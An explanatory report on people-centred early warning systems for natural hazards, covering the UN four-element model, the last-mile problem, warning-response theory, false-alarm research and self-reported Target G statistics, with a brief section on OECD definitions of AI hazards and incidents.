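# People-Centred Early Warning Systems, the Last Mile, and Whether the Model Suits AI Hazards

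## The four elements of an early warning system and the UN plan to extend them to everyone

An early warning system consists of the people, instruments, messages and plans that let those at risk act before a hazard does harm. Governments, scientists and communities run such systems for storms, floods, droughts, tsunamis, volcanic eruptions, locust plagues and famine. Disaster specialists call a system people-centred if its builders design it with and for the people at risk, and judge it by whether those people can act rather than by whether it sent a warning. The United Nations aims to cover everyone with early warning systems by the end of 2027. However, many warnings change nothing, a failure called the last-mile problem.

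The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) maintains the standard vocabulary. Under its 2016 definition, an early warning system integrates hazard monitoring and forecasting, risk assessment, communication and preparedness so that individuals, communities, governments and businesses can "take timely action to reduce disaster risks in advance of hazardous events". *Global early warning systems for natural hazards* (Basher, 2005) quotes an older UN definition, which described early warning as providing timely and effective information that allows individuals exposed to a hazard to act. The 2016 definition adds governments and businesses to the recipients and counts preparedness as part of the system.

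The glossary of PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. Exposure means that people, houses or other assets are where the hazard can reach them. Vulnerability means the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make them more likely to suffer from it. UNISDR, the UN secretariat that later became UNDRR, gives the example in *Basics of early warning* of torrential rain, which causes no disaster over the open ocean but may cause landslides and kill many people when it falls on a shanty town below a hillside stripped of trees.

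Lead time, the interval between a warning and the harm it warns of, varies greatly between hazards. An earthquake system can shut down distant machinery a few seconds before the shaking arrives, because electromagnetic signals travel faster than seismic waves. Drought develops more slowly, with soil losing its moisture over months.

### How the model took shape

The Indian Ocean tsunami of 26 December 2004 made early warning a top priority for the UN. In January 2005 Secretary-General Kofi Annan called for a global warning system covering all hazards and every country. That month, governments meeting in Kobe, Japan, adopted the Hyogo Framework for Action, a ten-year agreement on reducing disasters. It called for people-centred systems, with warnings that people would understand and that would tell them how to act. Annan then requested a worldwide survey of existing warning systems. Most of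 the work fell to the Platform for the Promotion of Early Warning, a small UN office in Bonn that collected good practice and pressed governments to build warning systems into policy.

Reid Basher, who worked at the Platform, presented its model to a Royal Society meeting in London in October 2005. Under the model, a complete system has four elements: risk knowledge, monitoring and forecasting, dissemination and communication, and response capacity. Basher judged that all four had failed in the tsunami. He credits the people-centred idea to a UN conference held in Bonn in October 2003, fourteen months before the tsunami.

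It criticised the kind of system that meteorologists called "end to end", in which observations feed a model, the model produces a forecast, and experts pass a warning to users. Basher considered this an improvement on older arrangements that had concentrated only on technology, but found several faults. The system focused on the hazard, with much less attention to who was vulnerable and what they could do. Separate agencies handled separate hazards. Users had trouble understanding forecast uncertainty and false alarms, which are warnings that no hazard follows. They tended to mistrust the experts because nobody had involved them in the design, and politicians had little reason to fund a system that the public did not feel was its own.

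The main example was Hurricane Katrina, which had struck New Orleans two months before the London meeting. Forecasters had described the wind, surge and rain accurately and repeatedly, many hours ahead, but the official and public response was still inadequate. There was also a gap in risk knowledge, because neither politicians nor the public had grasped how weak the levees were. Katrina shows that a good forecast does not guarantee an adequate response, although one case cannot establish how often good forecasts fail to produce one.

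The remedies Basher listed include town meetings at which residents map their own risks, surveys of whether the public trusts the service, a formal role for public representatives in overseeing its design, social training for technical staff, drills, and monuments that remind people of past disasters. Basher conceded that most people take no interest in early warning until something threatens them, and are happy to leave it to experts the rest of the time. A people-centred system therefore needs public participation during the periods when people are least inclined to take part.

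### The four elements in turn

Risk knowledge produces maps and records showing where a hazard strikes, how often, how severely, and who and what is in its way. Hydrologists, engineers, planners and social scientists compile them with disaster agencies. UNISDR asked three questions of any country: does it know its hazards and vulnerabilities well, what patterns and trends do they follow, and are risk maps and data widely available? *Developing Early Warning Systems* (2006), from the Third International Conference on Early Warning in Bonn that March, gives a longer list. It recommends that governments review the data every year, consider gender, disability and access to infrastructure, and include historical and indigenous knowledge.

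Monitoring and forecasting turns measurements into predictions and predictions into warnings. National weather and river services do most of this work, along with observatories and universities. The UN asks whether they measure the right things, whether the forecasts have a sound scientific basis, and whether warnings can be accurate and timely. The 2006 checklist includes a warning centre staffed 24 hours a day, back-up power, agreements to exchange data between countries that share a river, and a test of the whole system at least once a year.

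Even a well-equipped centre works with probabilities. Instruments never capture the starting conditions completely, and the errors carry through the model, so even a simple order to leave rests on an uncertain forecast. Tsunami warnings in 2005 relied mainly on seismic readings, which predict the sea's behaviour poorly, and false alarms were common. Basher also noted that models of how people receive and respond to warnings were far less developed than models of the hazards.

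Dissemination and communication gets the warning to everyone at risk, in a form they can use. Disaster agencies, broadcasters, local officials, businesses and volunteers share the task. The UN asked whether warnings reach all those at risk, whether people understand them, and whether the information is clear and usable. The Third International Conference on Early Warning recommended using several channels at once, in case one fails, with sirens, flags or messengers on foot for remote places. Its checklist includes messages that alert only people in the area in danger, a way to confirm that warnings arrived, and an announcement when the threat has ended. It also includes instructions for livestock and pets. In the discussion after Basher's talk, an audience member pointed out that many people refuse to evacuate without their pets, and Basher answered that a poor farmer's animals may be the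 family's most critical assets.

Response capacity is the ability of the people and institutions that receive a warning to act on it. It consists of plans, escape routes, shelters, practice and some trust. Local governments, schools and community organisations build most of it. The checklist's questions for this element are whether response plans are current and tested, whether they use local abilities and knowledge, and whether people are ready to react. The checklist also covers the credibility of warnings here. It advises authorities to keep false alarms few, tell the public about improvements, and issue warnings through sources that people already respect, including spiritual leaders. It also recommends teaching residents to recognise simple natural signs, so that they can move without waiting for a message.

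Basher insisted that the four elements are not a sequence, although the list reads like one. Each element has direct two-way links with each of the others. Residents' knowledge of past floods improves the hazard map, and the content of a useful message depends on what they are able to do. People at risk can also do part of the monitoring. *Analysis-Disaster warning systems race to keep pace with galloping climate risks* (Jessop, Aquino and Sharma, 2026) describes Raquel Izarra, a resident of an eastern suburb of Lima, who climbs to her roof twice a day in the rainy season to measure the rainfall. UNDRR included a feedback mechanism in its notes on the definition and warned that failure in one component, or poor coordination between components, could make the whole system fail.

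The United Nations' *Global Survey of Early Warning Systems* (2006), which Annan had requested, appeared at the same Bonn conference. It found that dissemination and preparedness were the weakest elements in both developed and developing countries. Warnings might not reach the people who had to act, might be hard to understand, or might not address their concerns. The survey traced this to weak political commitment, poor coordination and a lack of public participation in designing and running the systems. It drew largely on existing documents, including reports that 122 governments had submitted for the Kobe conference, with updates from 23 countries and 20 international agencies. It therefore records where officials and experts saw gaps, but does not measure how many warnings failed or why.

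### One flood through all four elements

An imaginary river town shows how the elements depend on each other. Water takes ten hours to flow from a gauge in the hills to the town's lowest lane.

Before the rainy season, the district engineer draws a flood map from old high-water marks and a ground survey. Residents correct the map because they know that the footbridge floods first, and that the households in the lowest lane keep cattle and will not leave them behind. The engineer works out the gauge reading at which water reaches that lane.

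The river passes that level at nine one evening. The forecaster on duty checks the reading against the rainfall, runs the river model and issues a warning at ten, nine hours before the water is due. The district officer needs an hour to confirm it and set off the siren. Local radio names the lane, says the water is expected at seven in the morning, and tells people to take the school road and avoid the footbridge. Volunteers knock on the doors of households without a radio and reach the last one at one. That family has practised the walk, and needs three hours to gather the animals and help a grandmother up the hill. They are at the school, on high ground, by four, three hours before the water is expected.

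Small changes would use up the time the family has to spare. If nobody checks the gauge until the morning shift at six, they have an hour at best. If the message gives only the river's height at a gauge they have never seen, they may spend the night finding out whether it affects them. Without an agreed route, they may try the footbridge.

The officer needs one hour, the volunteers two and the family three, so a warning has to leave the forecast office at least six hours before the water arrives. A more precise forecast issued four hours ahead would improve the weather service's own statistics but come too late for this household. Forecasters can only know that if somebody tells them how long the last family needs, so information about response capacity has to feed back into monitoring. After the flood, residents report where the water went, and the engineer redraws the map.

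### Early Warnings for All

On 23 March 2022, Secretary-General António Guterres announced that the UN would lead an effort to protect every person on Earth with early warning systems within five years. According to his speech, reproduced in WMO (2023), a third of the world's people, mainly in the least developed countries and small island states, were still not covered by one. Guterres asked the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN agency for weather, climate and water, to write a plan, which he presented that November at the COP27 climate conference in Egypt. The initiative is called Early Warnings for All.

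The UN plan's stated scope is hazardous weather, water and climate events, which is narrower than the system for all natural hazards that Annan had wanted. The favoured form is a multi-hazard early warning system, which covers several hazards and their combined or cascading effects. Such a system saves money by sharing staff and channels. Equipment and habits used every year for storms are also more likely to work when a rarer hazard, such as a tsunami, comes. Basher had supported the approach but cautioned that tsunamis and storm surges, though both flood the coast, differ in detection, lead time and the right response, and that a shared system should not impose central control on the separate services.

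*Early Warnings for All*, the 2023 to 2027 action plan by Nitu, Stuart and colleagues, divides the work along the four elements, which the initiative calls pillars. It estimates that $3.1 billion in new investment is needed. The United Nations' *Early Warnings for All* page names one lead agency for each element.

| Element | Lead agency | New investment sought | Related Target G indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
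| Risk knowledge | UNDRR | $374 million | G-5: risk information that people can obtain, understand and use |
| Monitoring and forecasting | WMO | $1.18 billion | G-2: multi-hazard monitoring and forecasting systems |
| Dissemination and communication | International Telecommunication Union | $550 million | G-3: people covered by warning information |
| Response capacity | International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies | $1 billion | G-4: local governments with a plan to act on warnings; G-6: people protected by evacuation before the event |

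Half of the money would go to the two elements that the 2006 survey found weakest. The UN's publicity about the total cost is less reliable. The Climate Centre's *COP27* (2022), a news item from the Red Cross movement, quotes a WMO press release that puts the cost of reaching everyone at 50 cents per person per year, but $3.1 billion spread over eight billion people and five years is about 8 cents per person per year.

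The last column of the table refers to the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction, the agreement that succeeded Hyogo and runs from 2015 to 2030. Its Target G is to make multi-hazard early warning systems and risk information more widely available and accessible. Early Warnings for All has an earlier deadline for much the same goal and uses Target G's indicators, on which governments report their own progress. By November 2026, 136 countries had reported having a multi-hazard system, according to Global Issues' *From Japan to Rwanda, early warnings are saving lives* (2026).

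The plan describes success by restating the UN's earlier questions almost word for word as statements: warnings reach everyone at risk, people understand them, and response plans are up to date and tested. The indicators are less detailed. G-3 concerns whether warning information covers people, who may still not understand the message or have anywhere to go. Only G-6 depends on what people did after a warning, and it counts only evacuation, which is one kind of protective action (anything a recipient does to reduce harm). A country could improve its score on several indicators even if the family in the lowest lane still didn't evacuate.

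### The last mile

The phrase "last mile" refers to the steps between the issue of a warning and protective action by the people it is meant for. The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC), which leads on response capacity in the UN initiative, used the phrase in the title of a chapter on people-centred warning in its *World Disasters Report 2009*. According to the chapter, some disaster managers had adopted the term because it conveyed that warnings, and the means of acting on them, often fail to reach the people in greatest need. Preparedness programmes miss these people because of their age, gender, culture or wealth.

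That explanation covers two different failures. In the first, the message never arrives because the household has no radio, lives beyond the range of the siren or speaks a different language from the announcer. In the second, the message arrives but the recipient cannot act on it for lack of transport, money, a safe place to go, or confidence that the house and animals will still be there afterwards. More transmitters may fix the first problem but will not help with the second. Research with survivors of the 2000 floods in Mozambique, which the chapter cites, suggested other reasons why people do or do not heed a warning, including power, attachment to a place, flexibility of lifestyle and personality. Critics of the "last mile" metaphor prefer to speak of the "first mile" and want people at risk to shape a system from the start instead of receiving its output at the end.

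### AI hazards

UNDRR's terminology already covers hazards of human origin, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has applied part of it to artificial intelligence. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI disaster as a serious AI incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources. This definition is based on the definitions of disaster that UNDRR and the IFRC use.

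An AI incident, in their scheme, is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads to actual harm. An AI hazard is an event, circumstance or series of events in which that development, use or malfunction "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". The harms are injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of legal obligations that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Near misses count as hazards, and a hazard may arise from a system's design, training or operating context at any stage of the system's life. People ask whether the four-element model could work for AI hazards because a hazard, by this definition, has not yet caused harm, so there may be time to detect it, warn those exposed and help them act.

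## Theories of what must happen between a forecast and a protective act

A warning issued in time can still fail at several points before anyone acts on it. Sociologists began to study those points in the 1950s, and by 1990 there were about 200 publications on how the public responds to disaster warnings. Mileti and Sorensen (1990) reviewed them for the US Federal Emergency Management Agency in *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* and arranged the findings as a series of stages.

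### From hearing to acting

A person first has to hear the warning. People out of range of the siren will not hear it, and neither will people who have the television on but aren't listening. Those who hear the warning then have to understand it, which means attaching some meaning to it, though this may not be the meaning the forecaster intended. One resident pictures a flood as a high wall of water and another as ankle-deep runoff. Some people take a 50% chance to mean that an event is certain, and others that it is unlikely.

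Next, people have to believe that the threat is real and the message accurate. They also have to believe that the warning applies to them, because someone who accepts that the river will flood may still assume that their own street will stay dry. Then they decide what to do, but a decision does not always lead to action. A family that decides to leave may be delayed by a missing pet. According to Mileti and Sorensen, people generally do what they think is best for them, even when an expert considers it irrational.

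Most people go through these stages more than once, starting again with each new piece of information. Most try to check the warning with another source, and they ring friends and relatives to ask what they make of it and what they are going to do. These calls are the main reason telephone lines jam after a public warning. Checking helps people to understand the warning, believe it and see that it concerns them, but it also uses up lead time. If the family in the imaginary river town had spent two hours calling cousins, they would have reached the school with one hour to spare instead of three.

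People check a warning less when it is detailed and they hear it repeatedly. An official who wants them to leave quickly therefore does better to repeat a specific message often than to give a brief one. The message should describe the danger, where and when it is expected, and what to do. Mileti and Sorensen list "keep it simple" among the myths about public warnings, because people who have just been warned want more information than a warning usually contains.

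The evidence behind the stages is uneven. Most of the studies relied on simple correlations, and few researchers had asked why some people never hear a warning. The order of the stages is also not fixed. Mileti and Sorensen mention a teenager who evacuates for the chance to miss school and see friends, and an older woman who leaves only because her daughter insists. In the Alerting Authority podcast episode *How People React to Alerts*, Sorensen discusses the stage account alongside the Protective Action Decision Model, a later theory of household response.

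### The last mile as a product of probabilities

The stages suggest a way to calculate how many people a warning protects. If nobody can reach a stage without passing the one before it, the probability that a person at risk ends up protected is a product:

P(protected) = P(issued) × P(received | issued) × P(understood | received) × P(believed | understood) × P(able to act | believed)

The vertical bar means "given", so the second term is the probability that a person receives a warning, given that somebody has issued one. "Believed" includes thinking that the warning applies to oneself. The last term assumes that everyone who believes the warning and can act does act.

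Suppose, with invented figures, that forecasters issue a warning for 95% of floods and that 80% of the people at risk receive it. Of those, 80% understand it, 80% of those who understand it believe it, and 60% of those who believe it are able to act. Multiplying these rates (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6) gives about 0.29, so about seven in ten people at risk remain unprotected even though each stage looks tolerable by itself.

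| Change to the invented example | Share protected |
|---|---|
| None | 29% |
| Forecasters issue a warning for every flood | 31% |
| Everyone receives the warnings that forecasters issue | 36% |
| Understanding and belief both rise from 0.8 to 0.9 | 37% |
| Ability to act rises from 0.6 to 0.9 | 44% |

The result changes in proportion to each stage's figure. Raising the figure for issuing from 0.95 to 1 improves the result by about 5%, while raising the figure for ability to act from 0.6 to 0.9 improves it by 50%. The weakest stage therefore has the most room for improvement, although it may also cost the most to improve.

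The formula is exact only if each figure describes the people who passed all the earlier stages. Agencies are more likely to know the figures for the whole population, and multiplying those can mislead. For example, if 80 of 100 households receive the warning and 60 have the means to leave, multiplying gives 48 households that can do both, and implies that reaching the other 20 would protect 12 more. But if the 20 households that miss the warning because they have no telephone also have no transport and nowhere to go, then all 60 that can leave already receive it, and reaching the other 20 would protect nobody.

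Such overlaps are likely. Mileti and Sorensen found that people with few social ties are less likely both to hear a warning informally and to have a friend's house to go to. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) adds that members of socially isolated groups are more likely to respond late or not at all.

The stages also affect each other. The same features of a message improve understanding, belief and response, so better wording can raise several figures at once. But improving one stage can harm another. If forecasters catch every flood by warning far more often, and this lowers belief from 0.8 to 0.7, the share protected in the invented example drops from 29% to 27%. The formula also leaves out the older woman who leaves without believing the warning. It leaves out time too, so a family that passes every stage an hour too late counts as protected. The formula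 is useful for finding where a system loses people, but much less reliable for predicting what an improvement will achieve.

### When acting is worth the cost

Some people hear a warning, understand it, believe it and stay where they are for good reasons. The cost-loss rule, a standard tool in the economics of forecasting, describes their choice. Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss that acting would avoid, and p the probability of the flood. Acting costs C whether or not the flood comes. Staying costs L if it comes, which averages out at p × L. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when p × L is greater than C, or in other words when

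p > C / L

A hypothetical shopkeeper can spend $20 moving stock upstairs to save $1,000 worth of goods from a flood, so the threshold for acting is a 2% chance of flooding (20/1,000). A day labourer would lose $15 in wages and bus fares by leaving and could save $50 worth of belongings, so the labourer's threshold is 30%. If both understand a forecast that gives a 10% chance of flooding, the shopkeeper should still act, since spending $20 saves $100 on average, while the labourer would spend $15 to save $5 on average.

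A forecaster who warns the whole street has to add up everyone's costs and losses. With ten such shopkeepers and ninety such labourers, acting costs $1,550 in total and avoids a loss of $14,500, so the threshold is about 11%. That is too high for the shopkeepers and too low for the labourers, but it is right for a forecaster who must choose a single threshold and expects everyone to comply.

The example leaves out danger to life. If the flood might drown the labourer's family, the avoidable loss is far greater than $50 and the threshold falls steeply. Poverty can raise or lower the threshold, because a poor household suffers more than a rich one from losing a day's wages but also from losing its only cow. The rule does not apply to a household without the bus fare, which cannot leave at any probability. *Making Early Warning Systems Work for All* (Global Disaster Preparedness Center, 2026)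 lists, among the obstacles in last-mile communities, economic insecurity that makes people put their livelihoods before their safety.

If the labourer's threshold is the problem, lowering the cost of leaving will help where a louder warning would not. If the district sends a free bus and replaces most of the lost wages, so that leaving costs $3, the threshold falls from 30% to 6%, and the same 10% forecast becomes worth acting on.

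For communities as a whole, the ratio may be very low. Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022), in *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, cite work on flash floods by Schröter and colleagues (2008) that put the cost of acting at about 2% of the avoidable damage. At that ratio, a town should act on a 3% chance of flooding, even though 97 out of 100 such warnings would be false alarms. A sensible threshold can therefore produce many false alarms without anyone making a mistake.

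### False alarms and lost trust

The cost-loss rule treats every flood separately, so it omits the harm done if a false alarm makes people less willing to heed the next warning. Researchers call this reduced willingness the cry wolf effect. Sawada and colleagues built a simple mathematical model of it for floods by extending a model by Girons Lopez and colleagues (2017).

Each simulated year has a randomly drawn peak river flow and an imperfect forecast of it. A flood happens if the flow exceeds a fixed level, which represents the height of the levee. The forecasters issue a warning if they put the probability of a flood above their chosen threshold. Without a warning, the flood does its full damage. With a warning, the damage is multiplied by 0.2 raised to the power of people's preparedness, which is a number between 0 and 1. A fully prepared town therefore suffers 20% of the full damage,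 and a completely unprepared town suffers all of it.

Preparedness is the average of the community's memory of past floods and its trust in the warnings. Memory rises after a damaging flood and otherwise halves in about 25 years. In the basic version, trust rises by 0.1 after a correct warning, falls by 0.1 after a false alarm or a missed flood, and stays the same in a quiet year with no warning. With memory at 0.4 and trust at 0.8, preparedness is 0.6, and the next flood does 38% of its full damage if forecasters warn of it. Three false alarms beforehand would cut trust to 0.5 and preparedness to 0.45, and the same flood would do 48%, even ignoring the slight fading of memory.

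Sawada and colleagues ran the model for 1,000 simulated years per run. In one run, a string of false alarms in the 430s reduced trust. Forecasters correctly warned of a severe flood in year 452, but it did more damage than in the earlier model, which did not include trust. When acting on a warning had no cost, the earlier model favoured warning at almost any probability. Including trust raised the best threshold, because even false alarms with no immediate cost increase the damage from later floods. Trust mattered most behind high levees, where floods are too rare for people to keep remembering them or for forecasters to have many chances to show their accuracy. The choice of threshold also depended more on the public's reaction when forecasts were accurate than when they were poor.

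The modellers wrote the cry wolf effect into the model as an equation, so the results are not evidence that the effect exists. They show what would follow if people reacted in this way. The modellers acknowledge that data do not fully support their treatment of trust, and that nobody had made a systematic statistical study of the effect for floods. They gave memory and trust equal weight because there was no evidence about their relative importance.

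Researchers disagree about whether false alarms make people less likely to act on later warnings. Mileti and Sorensen concluded in 1990 that nobody had shown this effect to hold for warnings in general. Most later research concerns tornadoes in the United States, where about three in four warnings are false alarms. Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima review the main studies in *Does the Performance of a Flood Early Warning System Affect Casualties* (2025). Simmons and Sutter (2009) analysed more than 20,000 tornadoes and found more deaths and injuries in areas with a higher false alarm ratio, meaning the share of warnings that no tornado follows. Trainor and colleagues (2015) interviewed residents by telephone and found that those in areas with more false alarms took less protective action, even though they had no accurate idea of the local ratio. Lost trust would not easily explain this result,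 because people are unlikely to resent false alarms they have not noticed.

Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed the south-eastern states and found no significant link between the actual false alarm ratio and what people did. Residents who believed that false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter, the reverse of the cry wolf effect. The direction of cause is unclear, because people who often take shelter have more chances to notice that nothing came. In an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), which Sawada and colleagues describe, participants used forecasts to decide whether to treat a town's roads against ice. False alarms had so little effect that the experimenters saw no evidence that reducing them would much improve compliance.

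Kotani, who also co-authored the flood model, worked with colleagues to study 127 Japanese municipalities hit by the 2018 floods. Municipalities with a higher false alarm ratio had more deaths, more injuries and greater property losses, after adjustment for factors such as population, age and flooded area. But the ratios were available only for four whole prefectures, so the municipalities had at most four different values among them, and any other difference between the prefectures could produce the same pattern. The team also had to take the ratios from the 2018 floods and assume that they had been the same beforehand.

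A higher rate of missed floods was not associated with greater harm, and may even have been associated with fewer injuries. Kotani and colleagues suggest that people become more alert after a flood they were not warned about. They cite a survey by Okumura and colleagues (2001) in which people imagining their next evacuation advice rated the danger lower after a false alarm and higher after a missed event. The flood model captures this effect only partly, because in the model a missed flood strengthens memory but damages trust as much as a false alarm does.

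Data from phone alerts suggest that late alerts may damage trust more than false alarms do. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (2026) reports users' reactions to a 2025 earthquake near Marmara Ereğlisi in Turkey. Among people who received an alert but felt no shaking, 398 said they would trust alerts less in future, while 1,022 said their trust was unchanged. Most of those who lost trust had received the alert after the shaking. These responses concern trust after a single earthquake and do not show what people will do next time.

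Some of the disagreement may come from how the comparisons are made. In the flood model, losses change little when the warning threshold is near its best value, so if a country's warning criteria are already about right, comparing its regions will show only a faint effect. Sawada and colleagues recommend tracking how behaviour changes over time instead. Forecasters have reason to suspect that false alarms reduce trust in them somewhat, but they have no reliable estimate of how much, which makes the possible loss of trust a weak reason to withhold a warning when lives are at stake.

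### The first mile and the case for central authority

All these theories start with a forecast and follow it outwards. Advocates of the first mile object to that starting point and argue that local people should lead the design and operation of a warning system, and the response. Gaillard and Kelman (2018), in *The first mile of warning systems*, credit this argument to a 2014 chapter by Kelman and Glantz, which drew on older ideas from development work.

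Kelman and Fearnley raise this objection in *The first mile of warnings means putting people first* by asking how designers could know that people need and would use their warnings if reaching people is the final step. A message may tell residents to shelter in a school where other people regularly harass and assault them, or to store several days' food when they cannot afford enough for today. For such households, the last stage of the probability chain fails for reasons that existed before anyone made a forecast and that a conversation with them would have revealed.

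Designers can also be wrong about what counts as an improvement. Kelman and Fearnley point to US surveys in which people did not always want more warning of a tornado, although forecasters usually treat a longer lead time as a gain. Extra time made the tornado seem less deadly and encouraged some people to try to leave the area when they should have taken shelter.

Gaillard and Kelman describe a jail in San Mateo, in the Philippines, that held more than 550 inmates in five overcrowded cells. After a hasty and dangerous evacuation during a typhoon in 2009, the wardens drew up a new plan with the inmates, government agencies and outside scientists. Inmates formed small groups that paired older prisoners with younger ones. Each group had a box containing a torch, biscuits and water, and everyone practised repeatedly. When another typhoon came in September 2018, the jail was empty before the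 flood reached it. This is a single success without a comparison, but it shows that people with almost no freedom of movement can help plan their own evacuation.

The jail also illustrates the reply to the first-mile argument. The wardens watched the nearby river themselves, but the inmates depended on the government for buses, police and somewhere to go. A village can measure its own rain, but it cannot run a satellite or track a cyclone far out at sea. *Assessment of community-based flood early warning system in Malawi* describes a system with national, district and community levels, in which national agencies have gauging stations on the major rivers. Without these stations, communities downstream would have to learn about rising water from people upstream.

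Authority is also hard to hand over. IFRC's *Community early warning systems* contrasts national systems, which have a legal mandate, specialist staff and written procedures, with community systems, which rely on volunteers, develop by trial and error and rarely document what they do. If two villages on one road order evacuations in opposite directions, somebody needs the power to overrule them. A WMO team on public weather services has promoted national weather services as the "Single Official Voice" during severe weather. Mileti and Sorensen's review lends this some support, as it reports that inconsistent warnings leave people confused about what to do.

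However, the same review found that no single source is credible to everyone, and recommended that officials, scientists and familiar local figures issue warnings together. IFRC also lists the belief that a single source is best among its warning myths. These positions are compatible if one body decides the content of the warning and many people pass it on.

The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. Gaillard and Kelman write that neither the top-down nor the bottom-up approach should dominate. Anticipation Hub's *Warnings as Social Processes*, an article from researchers at University College London who favour the first mile, calls for clearly defined authority. IFRC's ideal is a local government with a mandate to work with communities, and information that flows both ways. The two sides still disagree about who decides on the design and in what order the work should be done. Long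 before any warnings go out, IFRC would build the capacity to respond, because it considers it unfair to warn people who have no means of acting.

The cost-loss rule gives a more exact reason for forecasters and households to share the work. The weather service can estimate p, the probability of the flood, far better than any household can. Only the household knows C, the cost of leaving, and L, the loss that leaving would prevent. A forecaster who sets a threshold without asking about costs therefore has to guess C and L, while a village without a forecast has to guess p.

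Consulting the village only partly solves the problem, because C and L differ from house to house. Kelman and Fearnley warn that local leaders may not know what the poorest or most excluded residents need, or may know and still discriminate against them. A committee of shopkeepers would choose a threshold of 2%, but labourers on the same street would still ignore most of the resulting warnings.

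## Country statistics on warning systems and disaster deaths

Under Target G, governments score their own warning systems, and UNDRR collects the scores in a database called the Sendai Framework Monitor. Governments do not report how many people pass each stage between a forecast and a protective act. UNDRR and WMO have published a yearly report on the results since 2022. The best-known statistic about early warning comes from these reports. It is that countries with better systems have about one-sixth as many disaster deaths, relative to population, as countries with weaker ones.

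### How a country gets its score

The first edition, UNDRR and WMO's *TargetG MHEWS Report* (2022), sets out the method. A government gives its country between 0 and 1 on each of four indicators, one for each element, and the average is the comprehensiveness score, G-1:

G-1 = (G-2 + G-3 + G-4 + G-5) / 4

For monitoring and forecasting (G-2), the government judges whether each hazard has a well-staffed observing network, forecasts based on accepted scientific methods, timely warnings that describe likely impacts, and clear legal responsibilities. The dissemination score (G-3) is the share of exposed people covered by warning information, and the response capacity score (G-4) depends on how many local governments have a plan to act on warnings. For risk knowledge (G-5), the government judges whether its risk assessments are scientific, whether national institutions share and use them, and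 whether somebody is clearly responsible for the data.

A score below 0.25 counts as limited, 0.25 to 0.5 as moderate, 0.5 to 0.75 as substantial, and above 0.75 as comprehensive. Only a score of zero means a country has no multi-hazard system.

Some of the reporting rules are lenient. For G-3, a government may report the reach of its main medium instead of finding out who gets warnings, so a country where 90% of people can receive radio broadcasts could report 0.9 even if most radios are off at night. For G-4, a government need only count the local governments that have a plan, whether or not anyone has tested it. G-6, the evacuation indicator, is not included in the average. Governments that do report it may count only the people in official evacuation centres, which leaves out everyone who goes to a relative's house.

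Another problem is that averaging lets a high score on one element make up for a low score on another, even though one failed element can make a whole warning system fail. An imaginary country with perfect forecasts, complete radio coverage, plans in a fifth of its local governments and no usable risk information would score (1 + 1 + 0.2 + 0) / 4, or 0.55, which counts as substantial. In the probability chain, however, a zero at any stage means that nobody is protected.

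Outsiders can do little to check the scores. *Computing Target E from the Sendai Framework* (University of Texas at Austin, 2019) examined a neighbouring target, on disaster strategies, and found that the Monitor published countries' self-assessments without justification. A country that stops reporting under Target G also keeps its last score until it reports again. UNDRR and WMO acknowledged in 2022 that the indicators do not necessarily reflect how good or effective a system is. They added 53 optional indicators to fill the gap, but countries score themselves on these too. At the time, only about a third of WMO's members had ever evaluated how well their warning systems performed.

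### The count in 2026

The newest edition, *Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems 2026*, came out on 11 November 2026. It counts 136 countries, which is 70% of the world's total and 17 more than in March 2025, according to Global Issues. The 2025 edition counted 119. EconoTimes' *UN Report Links More Comprehensive Warning Systems to Lower Disaster Mortality* (2026) reports a 143% rise since 2015.

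Part of that rise may come from countries reporting systems they already had. The 2022 edition noted that many countries had a system but had not reported it. The count for 2015 has also risen, from 47 countries in the 2022 edition to 55 in UNDRR's current *Sendai Framework Monitor data and analytics*.

The total also includes many weak systems. Earlier in 2026, when the total was 128 countries, almost half (62) rated their own systems as limited to moderate.

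Secretary-General Guterres told the COP31 climate conference in Antalya that the gaps are widest in the least developed countries, small island states and countries affected by conflict. Small island states are the least likely to have a warning system, and the least developed countries have the lowest scores. UNDRR gives figures for these two groups and for landlocked developing countries, and some countries belong to more than one group. The scores and counts date from October 2025, and the death figures are yearly averages for 2015 to 2024.

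| Group | Countries reporting a system | Average score | Disaster deaths per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least developed countries | 26 of 44 | 0.44 | 1.76 |
| Small island developing states | 17 of 37 | 0.56 | 2.80 |
| Landlocked developing countries | 22 of 32 | 0.48 | 3.36 |
| World | 125 | 0.54 | 0.75 |

Risk knowledge is the weakest element. In 2022 its average score was 0.55, compared with 0.73 for response capacity, 0.78 for dissemination and 0.79 for monitoring and forecasting. It still ranked last in the 2025 edition, when fewer than a third of all countries reported having it, according to WMO's *Early warning systems reach new heights, but critical gaps jeopardize global progress* (2025).

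The UN's 2006 survey produced a different ranking, with dissemination and preparedness weakest. Countries may have improved both since then, and better dissemination accounted for the largest part of the rise in scores up to 2022. But dissemination is also the element that governments can score from radio and telephone coverage, so it may rank above risk knowledge partly because it is easier to score well on. Surveys that ask the public, such as the World Risk Poll, avoid this problem.

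### Six times fewer deaths

According to the 2026 edition, countries with limited to moderate systems have 6.1 times the disaster mortality of countries with substantial to comprehensive ones, and 3.2 times as many people affected. The 2022 edition explains how the UN made the comparison. It divided countries at a score of 0.5 and compared the disaster deaths each group had reported for 2005 to 2021. The lower-scoring group had 4.62 deaths per 100,000 people and the higher-scoring group had 0.60, a ratio of nearly eight.

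The ratio therefore compares stronger systems with weaker ones. Countries with a score of zero are in neither group, although the 2022 edition described the result as a comparison with countries that have "little or no early warning systems". By the 2024 edition, the ratio had changed to nearly six for deaths and nearly four for people affected (WMO and UNDRR, 2024). Countries enter the data, leave the lower group or revise their figures between editions, so the ratio can change without warnings becoming more or less effective.

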